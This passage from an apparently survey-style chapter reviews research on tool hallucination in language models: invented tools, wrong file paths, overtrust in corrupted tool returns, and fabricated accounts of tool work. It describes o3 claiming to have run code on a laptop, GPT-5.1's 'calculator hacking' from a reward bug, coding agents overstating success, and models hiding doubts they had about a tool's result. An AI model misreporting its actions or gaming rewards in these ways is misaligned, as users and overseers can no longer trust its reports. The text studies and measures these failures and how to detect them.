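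Switching thinking on and off is a cleaner test because the model stays the same, and it has only a small effect on invented tools. Out of 296 requests, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% in Qwen3-8B is four more responses, and the rise in Qwen3-32B is eleven. Differences that small could easily be chance, but the rise in Qwen3-8B's distractor rate, from 36.2% to 56.8%, is too large to dismiss that way. So thinking seems to make at least one model handle unsuitable tools worse, but these two models provide little evidence that it makes a model invent tools.

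The training experiment gives stronger evidence, since the no-tool rate rose by 6.6 points without thinking and by 55.4 with it. However, the model trained without thinking also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the other model. Some of the gap in hallucination may therefore come from how much training changed each model, rather than from thinking itself. A fairer comparison would use an early checkpoint of the thinking model, from when its reward was also 0.28.

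The abstract of the version published at a conference in July 2026 claims "a causal relationship" between reasoning training and tool hallucination. The paper's revised text calls reasoning the factor "most closely associated" with the rise, a more cautious wording that fits the evidence better.

The judge's rules matter too. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, had to mark a response as hallucinated if it called a missing tool, answered the request directly, or tried to create a suitable tool. Yin and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand and agreed with "the vast majority", but give no figure. One response they print as a hallucination contains no tool call, only the thought that recalibrating the sensors might help in choosing a route. If the judge also reads the reasoning, a model that writes more of it has more chances to be marked as hallucinating.

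Every request in the test is impossible, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether a model has become worse at recognising when a tool fits or just more likely to call tools in general. To distinguish the two, it would also need requests for which a tool call is the right response.

Ke, Yin (a different Yin) and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, tested the same two situations, no tool and an unsuitable tool, and added requests for which the model had the right tool. They found the opposite effect of thinking. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models made fewer wrong calls but also missed more calls that they should have made. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes similar missed calls, in which a thinking model tried to solve a computational problem by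 reasoning alone and got it wrong, while the same model without thinking correctly called the code tool.

The two results may be compatible, because Ke and colleagues counted only calls that the model made. A model that thinks, makes no call and then makes up an answer passes their test but fails Yin and colleagues'. The counting method and the prompts clearly make a big difference. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B made wrong calls on 1.1% of Ke and colleagues' distractor requests, whereas Yin and colleagues' judge found hallucinations on 36.2% of theirs. Yin and colleagues' instructions also told the model to "conduct function calling" where needed, which may have encouraged it to use the one tool it had.

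### Missing tools in frontier models

Anthropic ran a comparable test on its own models, using 500 prompts that needed tools the models didn't have, such as a database or a shell for running commands. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated on 64.9% of the prompts and Opus 4.6 on 74.0%. These earlier models often wrote out both a call and its result, as if the call had run. Claude Mythos Preview hallucinated on 15.2%, and tended to say it lacked the tool and suggest an alternative. Anthropic has since reported a rate of 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

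So the problem wasn't limited to small open models and was still common in some of the strongest models of early 2026. The figures also suggest that more capable models don't necessarily invent more tools, since Mythos Preview did far better than the weaker Opus models. They don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Anthropic changed many other things between models and may have trained the newer ones specifically to admit when a tool is missing.

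*HalluWorld* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning within individual frontier models, though on questions about simulated grid worlds that involved no tool calls. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and with a high reasoning budget. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum budget. Rates in most question categories hardly changed, but Sonnet's rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. This suggests that any general tendency of reasoning to produce hallucinations is weak in these models, but it doesn't show what happens when a tool is missing.

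### What changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while reading a text. They compared these before and after the mathematics training with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). One table, $K$, records how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs before training, and another, $L$, records the same after training. A measure of statistical dependence, written $h$ here, then compares the two tables:

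$$\text{CKA} = \frac{h(K, L)}{\sqrt{h(K, K)\, h(L, L)}}$$

The result is 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged and 0 if none of it remains. It stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for the tool requests. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the training disrupted how the model represents tools.

Another of their measurements casts doubt on this explanation. In the model they trained on tool tasks, the lowest values in the early layers were around 0.86 to 0.88 for both tool inputs and mathematics problems. This model had the no-tool rate of 90.2%, yet its representation of tool inputs had apparently changed less than the mathematics-trained model's. The comparison is rough, because the tool inputs came from the training tasks this time. The low values after mathematics training may only show that a model's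 activations change more on text unlike its training examples. Measuring a third kind of text, with neither tools nor mathematics, would have helped test that.

They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish correct responses from hallucinated ones using the model's activations. In the late layers, its accuracy was a little over 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ke and colleagues' detectors did much better, predicting wrong calls before the model had written anything, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the study excluded every prompt on which the model called a tool in only some of its eight attempts, which are presumably the hardest to predict.

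When Qwen3-4B was thinking, the detector worked poorly at the end of the prompt and much better at the end of the reasoning. Whether the model will make a wrong call seems to be settled during the reasoning, so reasoning can plausibly make a wrong call more or less likely.

### Making the model call less

Yin and colleagues tried two fixes on the model they had trained to think and call tools. They first added a sentence to its instructions: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." This lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

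Preference training lowered the no-tool rate more, to 55.8%, which undid about 60% of the earlier rise. This method takes pairs of responses to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In pairs where the tool was missing, the better response said so. Other pairs had the tool available and favored using it, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. But the reward on tool tasks still fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of about half of what the model had gained in training.

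Ke and colleagues' results contradict Yin and colleagues' conclusion that lowering hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", a strong conclusion to draw from one round of preference training on one model. Ke and colleagues adjusted the activations of six small models to make a call more or less likely, but only when a detector predicted a mistake. On average, the rate of wrong calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while the share of requests needing a tool on which the model called it correctly rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. About half of that second gain came from one model, Gemma-3-4B, which had hardly called tools before, but the other models didn't have to give up correct calls to avoid wrong ones. When Ke and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment on every request, without the detector, correct calls usually fell along with wrong ones.

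The method needs access to the model's activations, so only those who run the model can use it. It also doesn't help with invented arguments. Ke and colleagues could detect wrong arguments fairly well once the model had written the call, but adjusting the model's tendency to call tools didn't make the arguments any better or worse.

### Invented paths and names in coding agents

Invented arguments are common when a model works on software, since it has to refer to files and functions by their exact names. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, analysed 4,398 trajectories of SWE-agent, a system in which a language model edits and runs code to fix reported problems. They count a call as hallucinated if it takes for granted something that is false in the project at that moment. For a proposed call $a$ and a project in state $s$, they write:

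$$H(a, s) = \{\, p \in \phi(a) : \psi(p, s) = \text{false} \,\}$$

Here $\phi(a)$ is the set of conditions that the call relies on, such as "this file exists", and $\psi$ checks a condition against the project. The call is hallucinated if $H$ is not empty. This definition is broad, so a programmer who tries a likely path and learns from the error message that it is wrong has also made a hallucinated call.

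By this definition, 43.9% of the trajectories contained at least one hallucinated call. The share was 46.6% among trajectories that failed to fix the problem and 32.3% among those that succeeded. Failed trajectories averaged about 30 calls, compared with 16 for successful ones, so they had more chances for a mistake, and the gap doesn't mean that hallucinated calls caused the failures. The rates per call are closer, at 8.2% in failed trajectories and 6.2% in successful ones.

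Wrong file paths and directories made up 43% of the hallucinated calls, and missing Python packages or names made up another 42%. Most of the rest broke the format of SWE-agent's own tools. The model usually recovered in the cases where Shan and colleagues could trace what it did next, taking a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of these cases, it never tried the corrected call and continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task.

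Shan and colleagues found all these calls by searching the trajectories for error messages and then having people check the candidates, so they counted only calls that produced an error message. They would have missed a call that opened the wrong file if that file existed.

### Checking a call before it runs

Shan and colleagues' program, StateMirror, checks for these errors before the call runs. It reads the proposed command and any Python script the command would run, lists the conditions the call depends on, and checks each against the project without changing anything. Suppose a model writes a script that imports the name DVC from a package called dvc, but the package contains no such name. StateMirror finds the package but not the name, and warns the model that the import will fail. If it can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call through.

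Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 calls from failed trajectories, 1,401 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. It caught 1,011 of those and raised 64 false alarms. Qwen3.7 Plus, the best of three language models given the same task, caught 749 and raised 330 false alarms. StateMirror typically took 1.5 milliseconds per call, and Qwen3.7 Plus took almost 18 seconds.

StateMirror missed most of the other hallucinated calls because it couldn't determine everything a command needed from the command's text. Some requirements depend on values that exist only once the code is running, or on files that the code creates while running. Such cases were more frequent in successful trajectories, where StateMirror caught only 53% of the hallucinated calls.

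Better code analysis could remove some of these limitations, but this kind of check can't detect whether a call makes sense. The path to an outdated copy of a file passes because the file exists. The sensor calibration in the earlier example would also pass if the vehicle's identifier were real. Catching such errors requires information about what the user wanted, which the project's state doesn't contain.

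The warnings work well. In live runs, the model's first replacement for a blocked call ran successfully in 45 of 46 cases. Shan and colleagues also took 79 trajectories in which StateMirror had found a hallucinated call, replayed each up to that call, and let the model continue with the call blocked. These runs took 15.8% less time and used 11.8% fewer tokens than the originals. The model solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without the block, probably because an error message would have revealed most of the errors StateMirror catches a moment later.

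## Reporting tool work that was not done

After using its tools, the model writes an answer, which often includes an account of how it got there. The model makes a fabricated report when it tells the user something about a tool call or its result that the trajectory contradicts. In the town example, the invented confirmation from the national statistics office is a fabricated report.

A model can report tool work it didn't do even when it has no tools. Its training text contains many sentences like "I ran the script and it printed 42", mostly written by people who had run the script. The model learns when such sentences tend to appear, and it can write them without running anything. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't correct this. If people or other models grade the whole response, a claim to have checked the answer may even raise the score.

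Giving a model real tools makes its false claims about using them more believable. A user who knows that a chatbot can't run code has reason to doubt it when it claims to have run some. Once the chatbot can run code, the same claim is often true, and the user can't identify the false cases from the wording. The model can also mix real and invented work. If it lists five tests but ran only the first four, a user who looks up the first two in the log will find them both and probably stop there.

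### A laptop outside ChatGPT

In April 2025, the AI research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run Python in tests where it had no code interpreter. Its researchers first noticed this in conversations they wrote by hand. They then had another language model play the user in many more conversations, and searched the transcripts for patterns with Docent, their own analysis software.

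In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. In one case, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its answer.

Questioning a made-up claim often led to more made-up claims. In one conversation, o3 gave the user a large number and said it had used a program to generate the number and check that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error. When the user asked for the original number, o3 said it had closed the program and lost the number.

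Transluce proposed several causes, two of which apply particularly to reasoning models. The first is that training may reward only correct answers. A model then gets no reward for admitting that it can't run a program, and imagining the program's output may sometimes help it reach the right answer. The second is that OpenAI's system discarded the model's reasoning between turns. When a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, the model's input contained its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it had to guess.

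The discarded reasoning can explain the excuses, but not a false claim in the first answer, because o3 still had access to its reasoning when it wrote that answer. The outcome reward might explain the false claim, though nobody outside OpenAI could test this. Neither explains the MacBook detail very well. Imitation may explain it better, since people who report a program's output have normally run it on some computer, and a model imitating such reports will mention one too.

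The 71 transcripts don't measure how often the behaviour occurs, because Transluce was trying to provoke it. But it also occurred outside Transluce's tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions and said it had completed tasks when it hadn't.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released to ChatGPT users in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this calculator hacking and traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

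Suppose a user gives the model two census figures for a town and asks it to check the town's growth online. The model uses the browser tool to do the division, gets 0.075, and answers as though it had found the growth rate on a web page. The log shows a successful browser call just before the answer, which makes the false account more convincing to anyone who checks only whether the model used the browser.

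*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI measured this and 19 other behaviours. The researchers removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader then labelled the reply, and also used the model's reasoning when judging honesty. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check how accurate the forecast was.

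The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool outputs or inventing tool-backed results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
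| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 made a false statement about its tools in about one reply in 480. That count includes replies for which the model had no reason to use a tool, so the rate among replies that involve tools must be higher. The sample also leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These probably include much of the heaviest tool use.

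The forecast for false statements about tools was very close, but the one for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product. Forecasting how a model will misuse a tool seems to require an accurate copy of the tool. Williams and colleagues also found that their audit would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they tested this retrospectively on a single, fairly common behaviour.

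OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) used an earlier version of these forecasts and concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misaligned behaviour. In actual use, false statements about tools were more than three times as common as with GPT-5.2, though the rate was still low, at 0.2%.

The card lists calculator hacking under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests a second advantage for the model, since a calculation has no web page to cite.

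### Broken and missing tools

Developers can test for fabricated reports by making the work impossible and seeing whether the model admits it couldn't do it. For GPT-5, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes, then asked questions that required it. In another test, OpenAI gave the model coding tasks with an obstacle it couldn't overcome, such as a missing network connection. In a third, OpenAI removed the charts from questions about them. The table shows how often each model's response was deceptive, meaning it misrepresented the model's actions or reasoning.

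| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about a missing chart | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. This shows that a reward can teach a model to admit failure. But the training used the same three kinds of situation as the tests: obstructed coding tasks, broken tools and requests with missing content. On AbstentionBench, a public benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, the rate at which the model correctly abstained rose only from 44% to 53%. It measures something a little different, but the smaller gain suggests that the honesty learned in training carries over only partly to other situations.

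OpenAI also used a monitor to check models' reasoning for deception in a large set of conversations typical of ordinary use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If deception is rarer in ordinary use than in that test set, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. Some flagged cases are minor or don't involve tools, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the rates for GPT-5.4.

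Anthropic's test with missing tools checks for a related failure. *Honesty & Hallucinations* groups it with a second test, in which the prompt refers to material that isn't there. The newer Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos Preview on missing tools but worse on missing material, hallucinating on 8.2% of those prompts compared with 6.2% for Mythos Preview. So a model that is better at reporting that it lacks a tool may still invent the contents of a file that the user forgot to attach.

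When a tool is broken rather than missing, the model reads an error message, so a claim of success contradicts text in its own context. *DecepEval* (2026), a deception benchmark, tests this case with a cybersecurity task. The model has to revoke an account's credential and write a closing report, but the tool that reads the operation log fails, which aborts the revocation. Another model then compares the report with the trajectory. The failed call doesn't count against the model being tested. In the printed example, the model honestly disclosed both the failure and the incomplete verification in its report.

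### What coding agents claim about their work

Users often complain that coding agents invent results. A complaint alone is weak evidence, and an agent's admission isn't much stronger, because a model may apologise for a mistake it didn't make when a user challenges it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares disputed claims with records of the work. It covers 395 claims from real conversations in which a user had challenged the claim and the agent had conceded. The researchers could classify 339 of them, but the records didn't settle what had happened in the other 56.

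Overstated success was the most common problem, at 69.3% of the classified claims. The other categories were misreported observations, misattributed evidence and faulty technical explanations. In one conversation, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, since each block began with a comment. The agent did edit the code, but it had no evidence that the edit worked.

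After such a claim was challenged, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time. The 13 minutes do not include the time users spent reading and checking.

We can't tell from these cases how common the problem is, since all of them began with a complaint. Yang and colleagues therefore took a separate random sample of 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37.2%. That figure covers more than fabricated reports as defined here, because a claim also counted as unfaithful if it went beyond what the records established, as when an agent declares a feature complete after testing part of it. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two people labelling them independently.

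Coding agents seem to invent whole test runs much less often. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents. Two of them ran the tests before the final message in all 288 steps where the log could be read automatically. The study still confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had achieved.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined a sample of failed attempts. The agents had run at least one test in 99.7% of them, and in 61.3% the last test run passed and the agent claimed success. In half of those cases, the passing tests were the project's own full set, so the agent's report that the tests passed was true even though the work was wrong. In the other half, the agent had run only selected tests or a script of its own. If an agent reports that "all tests pass" after choosing which tests to run, the report is misleading because the user can't tell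 from it that the agent chose them.

Agents also report test results from a version of the code they have since changed. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build other agents, identified six cases where a model's final report on the agent it had built contradicted the records. In four of them, the model claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on two practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. It may have tested an earlier version and then made an edit that seemed harmless.

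The claims that running agents make about their own work also need checking. In *AgentSWE*, models modified existing agents. In 13 of 33 runs, the logs or output files contradicted the resulting agent's claims about its work in at least one test case.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) required an agent to state whether it had verified its work, and counted the claim as supported only if a relevant check had taken place after the last change to the code. One version of the agent made an unsupported claim in 22 of 510 runs (4%) and another in 32 (6%), a difference that could be chance. Both rates are far below Yang and colleagues' 37.2%, probably in large part because they concern a single yes-or-no statement, while a full work report may contain dozens of claims.

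### Checking a report against the log

A reader with access to the log can check every claim a report makes about an action or its result. For each claim, the reader looks for the call that would make it true and compares what the call did with what the model says it did. The claim is true if the two agree, embellished if the model overstates what a real call did or found, and invented if there is no such call.

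Suppose the model in the town example reports that it looked up the census figures, compared two sources, used code to calculate the growth, and confirmed the result with the national statistics office.

| Claim | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the census figures | A search that returned both figures | True |
| Compared two sources | The same search, which returned a single page | Embellished |
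| Calculated the growth in code | A division that returned 0.075 | True |
| Confirmed the result with the statistics office | Nothing | Invented |

The comparison has to cover the content and timing of each tool call, as well as the name of the tool. A reader who only looks for a browser call will miss calculator hacking, where the query sent to the browser is a sum. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol did run tests, but before the last change to the file, so they couldn't support a claim about the finished program.

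Yang and colleagues automated this procedure in a program called FaithDetector. It uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the checkable claims from a report, compare them with the log, and give evidence for each verdict. On 419 reports from their random sample, it scored 93.1% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same model scored about 80% when they let it search the log but simply asked it to find unfaithful claims in the report. The list of things to look for therefore helps, although the model does fairly well without it. The same team drew up the categories, labelled the reports and built the detector, so some of the advantage may come from matching their own idea of what counts as unfaithful. Labels from people outside the team would provide a better test.

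Fixed rules for detecting claims of success are cheaper than a language model, but their results can depend on how they are implemented. *BOBA* counts an agent as claiming success if one of its last three messages states success and the final message contains no hedge. When someone independently reimplemented the rules, the share of failed attempts in which the agent passed its last test and claimed success was 56.3% instead of 61.3%. The two versions almost agreed on whether the agent had run tests, which the log records directly, but it was harder to determine what the agent had claimed.

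None of this works without access to the log. A chatbot's user may see only the answer, perhaps with a short summary of the searches, while the company that runs the model keeps the full record. The user can ask the model what it did, but its answer may be unreliable, as o3's lost prime number shows. Repeating the work, as the user with the database did by restarting the server, is more reliable, but it means the user does some of the work they had handed to the model.

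Even a complete list of tool calls can be insufficient for checking a model's report, because a call can have effects that its text doesn't mention. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed a file in a project under the name of a module that Python would normally load from elsewhere, so an agent could run the file without naming it in a command. In one trial, the model glm-5.3 noticed the file and reported that the file had never run, but an independent audit had recorded 19 executions. The model may well have read nothing that contradicted its report. Only a record of what happened on the computer could show that the report was false.

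A vague claim, such as a model writing that it "carefully verified everything", is hard to check because no particular call would prove it wrong and almost any call could seem to support it. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore includes a middle category for when an agent claims that a failed test is unrelated to its changes or was already failing before them. The claim is supported if the agent ran the test on the original code, contradicted if the trajectory shows otherwise, and unverified if neither applies. The middle category avoids exaggerating the problem by treating every unverified claim as invented, or hiding it by treating them all as true.

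Claims that name a specific place in the code are easier to check, but a failed check still needs interpretation. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) tested ten claims by agents that they had fixed a fault, checking whether the named piece of code existed and whether the program used it. Four claims failed, but in two of them the agent had given the wrong location for the fix rather than invented the fix. Ten claims from one system are too few to estimate a general rate.

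Developers could make a model's reports easier to check by requiring it to cite the number of a logged tool call for each claim about its work. A program could then reject any claim that cites a call missing from the log. The program would still have to check the call and its result, since a model can cite a real call that doesn't support the claim.

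## Believing false returns and ignoring true ones

A model can call the right tool and describe its work honestly but answer wrongly because it trusted the return too much or too little. If the model in the town example finds the page with the misprinted 561,000 and answers 16.9%, it has believed a false return. If it works out 9.8% from memory, gets the correct 0.075 from the interpreter, and answers 9.8% anyway, it has ignored a true return. Training the model to trust its tools more would make it more likely to accept the interpreter's correct result, but also more likely to accept the misprint, so it has to judge each return separately.

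### Where false returns come from

A search tool can return a false figure because the page was wrong from the start or has become outdated, or because the search engine matched the wrong thing, such as another town with the same name. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) mentions stale data and mistaken matches, and *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) adds biased data and deliberate manipulation of sources. Outdated pages are probably the hardest to catch. A page from 2024 that names Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, for example, looks correct unless the reader notices its date.

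Some returns come from another language model. A search tool may return a generated summary instead of the pages, and many systems have a sub-agent, a second model that processes a document and returns a report. The main model receives the report without the document, so it can check the report only against its training and the text already in its context.

The model's own code can also return false results, because code can contain an error and still run to the end without an error message. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, looked for such errors in the work of DS-STAR, an agent that analyses data files and repeatedly checks its own results. The agent scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks, and in 405 of those (69.8% of the failures and 38% of all tasks) it delivered a wrong result that looked normal, with no warning.

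In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. Its code merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the interpreter paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which a database query runs cleanly but leaves out a filter. The model may even write that it excluded trial accounts, although the query counted them.

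### False returns planted in three tools

To find out how readily models accept false returns, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted three tools on purpose and tested 14 models with them. (This is a different Yang from the one who studied coding agents' work reports.)

With web search, the models answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA. They chose their own queries, and another language model rewrote the results to support a particular wrong answer. With the sub-agent, the models summarised papers and novels using its five-sentence reports, and in each report Yang and colleagues had replaced one main claim with a false one. For example, they changed the report on the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to say that the Transformer used convolution instead of attention. With code, the models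 did 300 one-line calculations. The test software multiplied or divided every number the interpreter printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is how often the final answer contains the false content, among runs in which the model saw it. A high rate doesn't by itself show that a model trusts the tool too much, because a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to accept one from a tool. The override rate therefore counts only the questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, here in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

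| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models varied most on code, where adoption ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano did 93.6% of the calculations correctly without the tool, but with it gave the false result in 60.2% of runs on those same calculations. No model did well with search, where the lowest adoption rate was 41.1%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

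The models rejected some false returns, mostly those that were easy to recognise. They adopted 56.3% of the false calculations that kept the right sign, but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13.0% of false sums and 57.1% of false logarithms, which are harder to check without a tool. In search, they adopted an answer of the wrong kind, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of runs, and an invented name or absurd number in 36.9%.

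The override rate was almost the same for facts that never change (53.9%) as for fast-changing ones (56.1%), even though deferring to a search engine makes more sense when a model's training data may be out of date. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when they were given the corrupted results.

These search results were unusually misleading because the rewriting removed the correct answer from every page, including those the model found in later searches. On the real web, some pages would usually disagree. In a similar test in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a small model recovered most of its accuracy when later searches returned correct pages. Naturally occurring tool errors also seem to do less damage. In *ToolGate* (2026), a study of models that answer questions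 about images, a wrong tool output overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). That figure is rough because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on at least one relevant label in 35% of cases.

The code test has a different weakness, which is that real interpreters hardly ever print a wrong logarithm. A model that relies on the interpreter over its own arithmetic is therefore following a good rule, and the instructions also told the models to use the tool. The errors that Yan and colleagues found are far more common in practice, but to catch them a model has to treat its own code as possibly wrong.

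Even so, the models could have rejected many of the false calculations. When six of them received the same false numbers from the user instead of the interpreter, they adopted only 1.8% rather than 40.2%, presumably because they did the calculation themselves. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to use. Adoption did not drop in this way for search results, which the six models adopted about equally often from the user (77.4%) and from the tool (75.4%).

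### Stronger models, harder tasks and more thinking

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models adopted the false answer in 48.9% to 59.3% of the runs in which they saw it, and their override rates were 33.3% to 40.0%. The override rates are imprecise because they rest on few questions. Sonnet 5's, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 13.6% to 54.5%.

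An adoption rate also leaves out how often a model receives the false answer. Grok received it on every question and Sonnet on only 60%. Sonnet therefore gave the false answer on about 36% of all questions, compared with 49% for Grok, even though Sonnet had the higher adoption rate.

On harder tasks, override rates were 47.3% for questions that combine several facts and 21.4% for mathematical word problems. The highest rate, 91.9%, was for multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read. The models got only 40.3% of these questions right without the report, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so many of the correct answers that the report overrode may have been lucky guesses.

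In another test, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table, and use it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct information, the models got more than 98% of the tasks right. When both tools returned false information, accuracy fell to 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from search. The models also often gave up facts and calculations they could get right without tools, with override rates from 48.3% to 65.6%.

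Yang and colleagues compared standard versions of two Qwen3 models with versions that think before answering. The thinking versions adopted fewer plausible false returns from all three tools.

| Model | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, standard | 81.9% | 42.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 63.1% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 75.7% | 38.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7% | 35.5% | 19.2% |

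This is the reverse of what Yin and colleagues found for tool hallucination, which was more common in models that reason at length. Both results could hold if thinking makes a model more likely to call a tool but also more likely to check what it returns. Thinking didn't help with the sub-agent, though, where override rates rose slightly, from 21.4% to 22.7% in the larger model and from 21.5% to 24.0% in the smaller one. That may be because a model can redo a calculation while it thinks but can't consult a document it never received.

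### Doubts that never reach the user

In many of these runs, the model had noticed the problem. Yang and colleagues used a language model to examine the final reasoning in runs that ended with a plausible false answer. In the code task, the two thinking Qwen models had mentioned some conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of such runs. In 73.0% and 64.2% of them, the models had stated the correct value and then given the user the false one. The conflict counts, unlike the correct-value counts, overstate how often the models doubted the number, because they include remarks about things like rounding.

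The smaller Qwen model never warned the user in its 355 runs of this kind, and the larger one did so in 12 of 173. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that contained false search or code results included a warning, and two thirds of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer warned the user in about half of its search runs, so a model can learn to do this. The required format may have made other models less likely to warn, since each answer to a search or code question had to end with a single final value.

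Checking the answer against the log, as in the previous section, wouldn't reveal these errors, because the model accurately reports the number the interpreter returned. But the user doesn't learn that the model had a better answer or a reason to doubt that number.

### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts for six of the models. "Compare" told the model to check a return against its own knowledge, "verify" to make a different follow-up call if the two conflicted, and "disclose" to tell the user about conflicting evidence. The table shows how often the models still adopted plausible false returns.

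| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The "compare" instruction reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made the models less accurate when the returns were correct. In search, their accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, and nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3-30B, which dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. The planted answer reached Qwen on only 204 of the 418 questions under "compare", compared with 381 under "verify". Qwen probably answered many questions from memory instead of searching.

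"Verify" preserved accuracy when the tool returned correct results, so Yang and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise. Their search test may understate its value, because a model that searched for a second source found the same false answer. On the real web, a second search would sometimes find a correct page.

Reliability labels on search results had less effect. When the models were told to consider the labels, they adopted 70.3% of false answers marked "low" and 74.9% of those marked "high". Without that instruction, the labels made no significant difference. But every result in a run carried the same label, so the model had no higher-rated source to use instead. Labels might help more when a model has to choose between a reliable page and an unreliable one.

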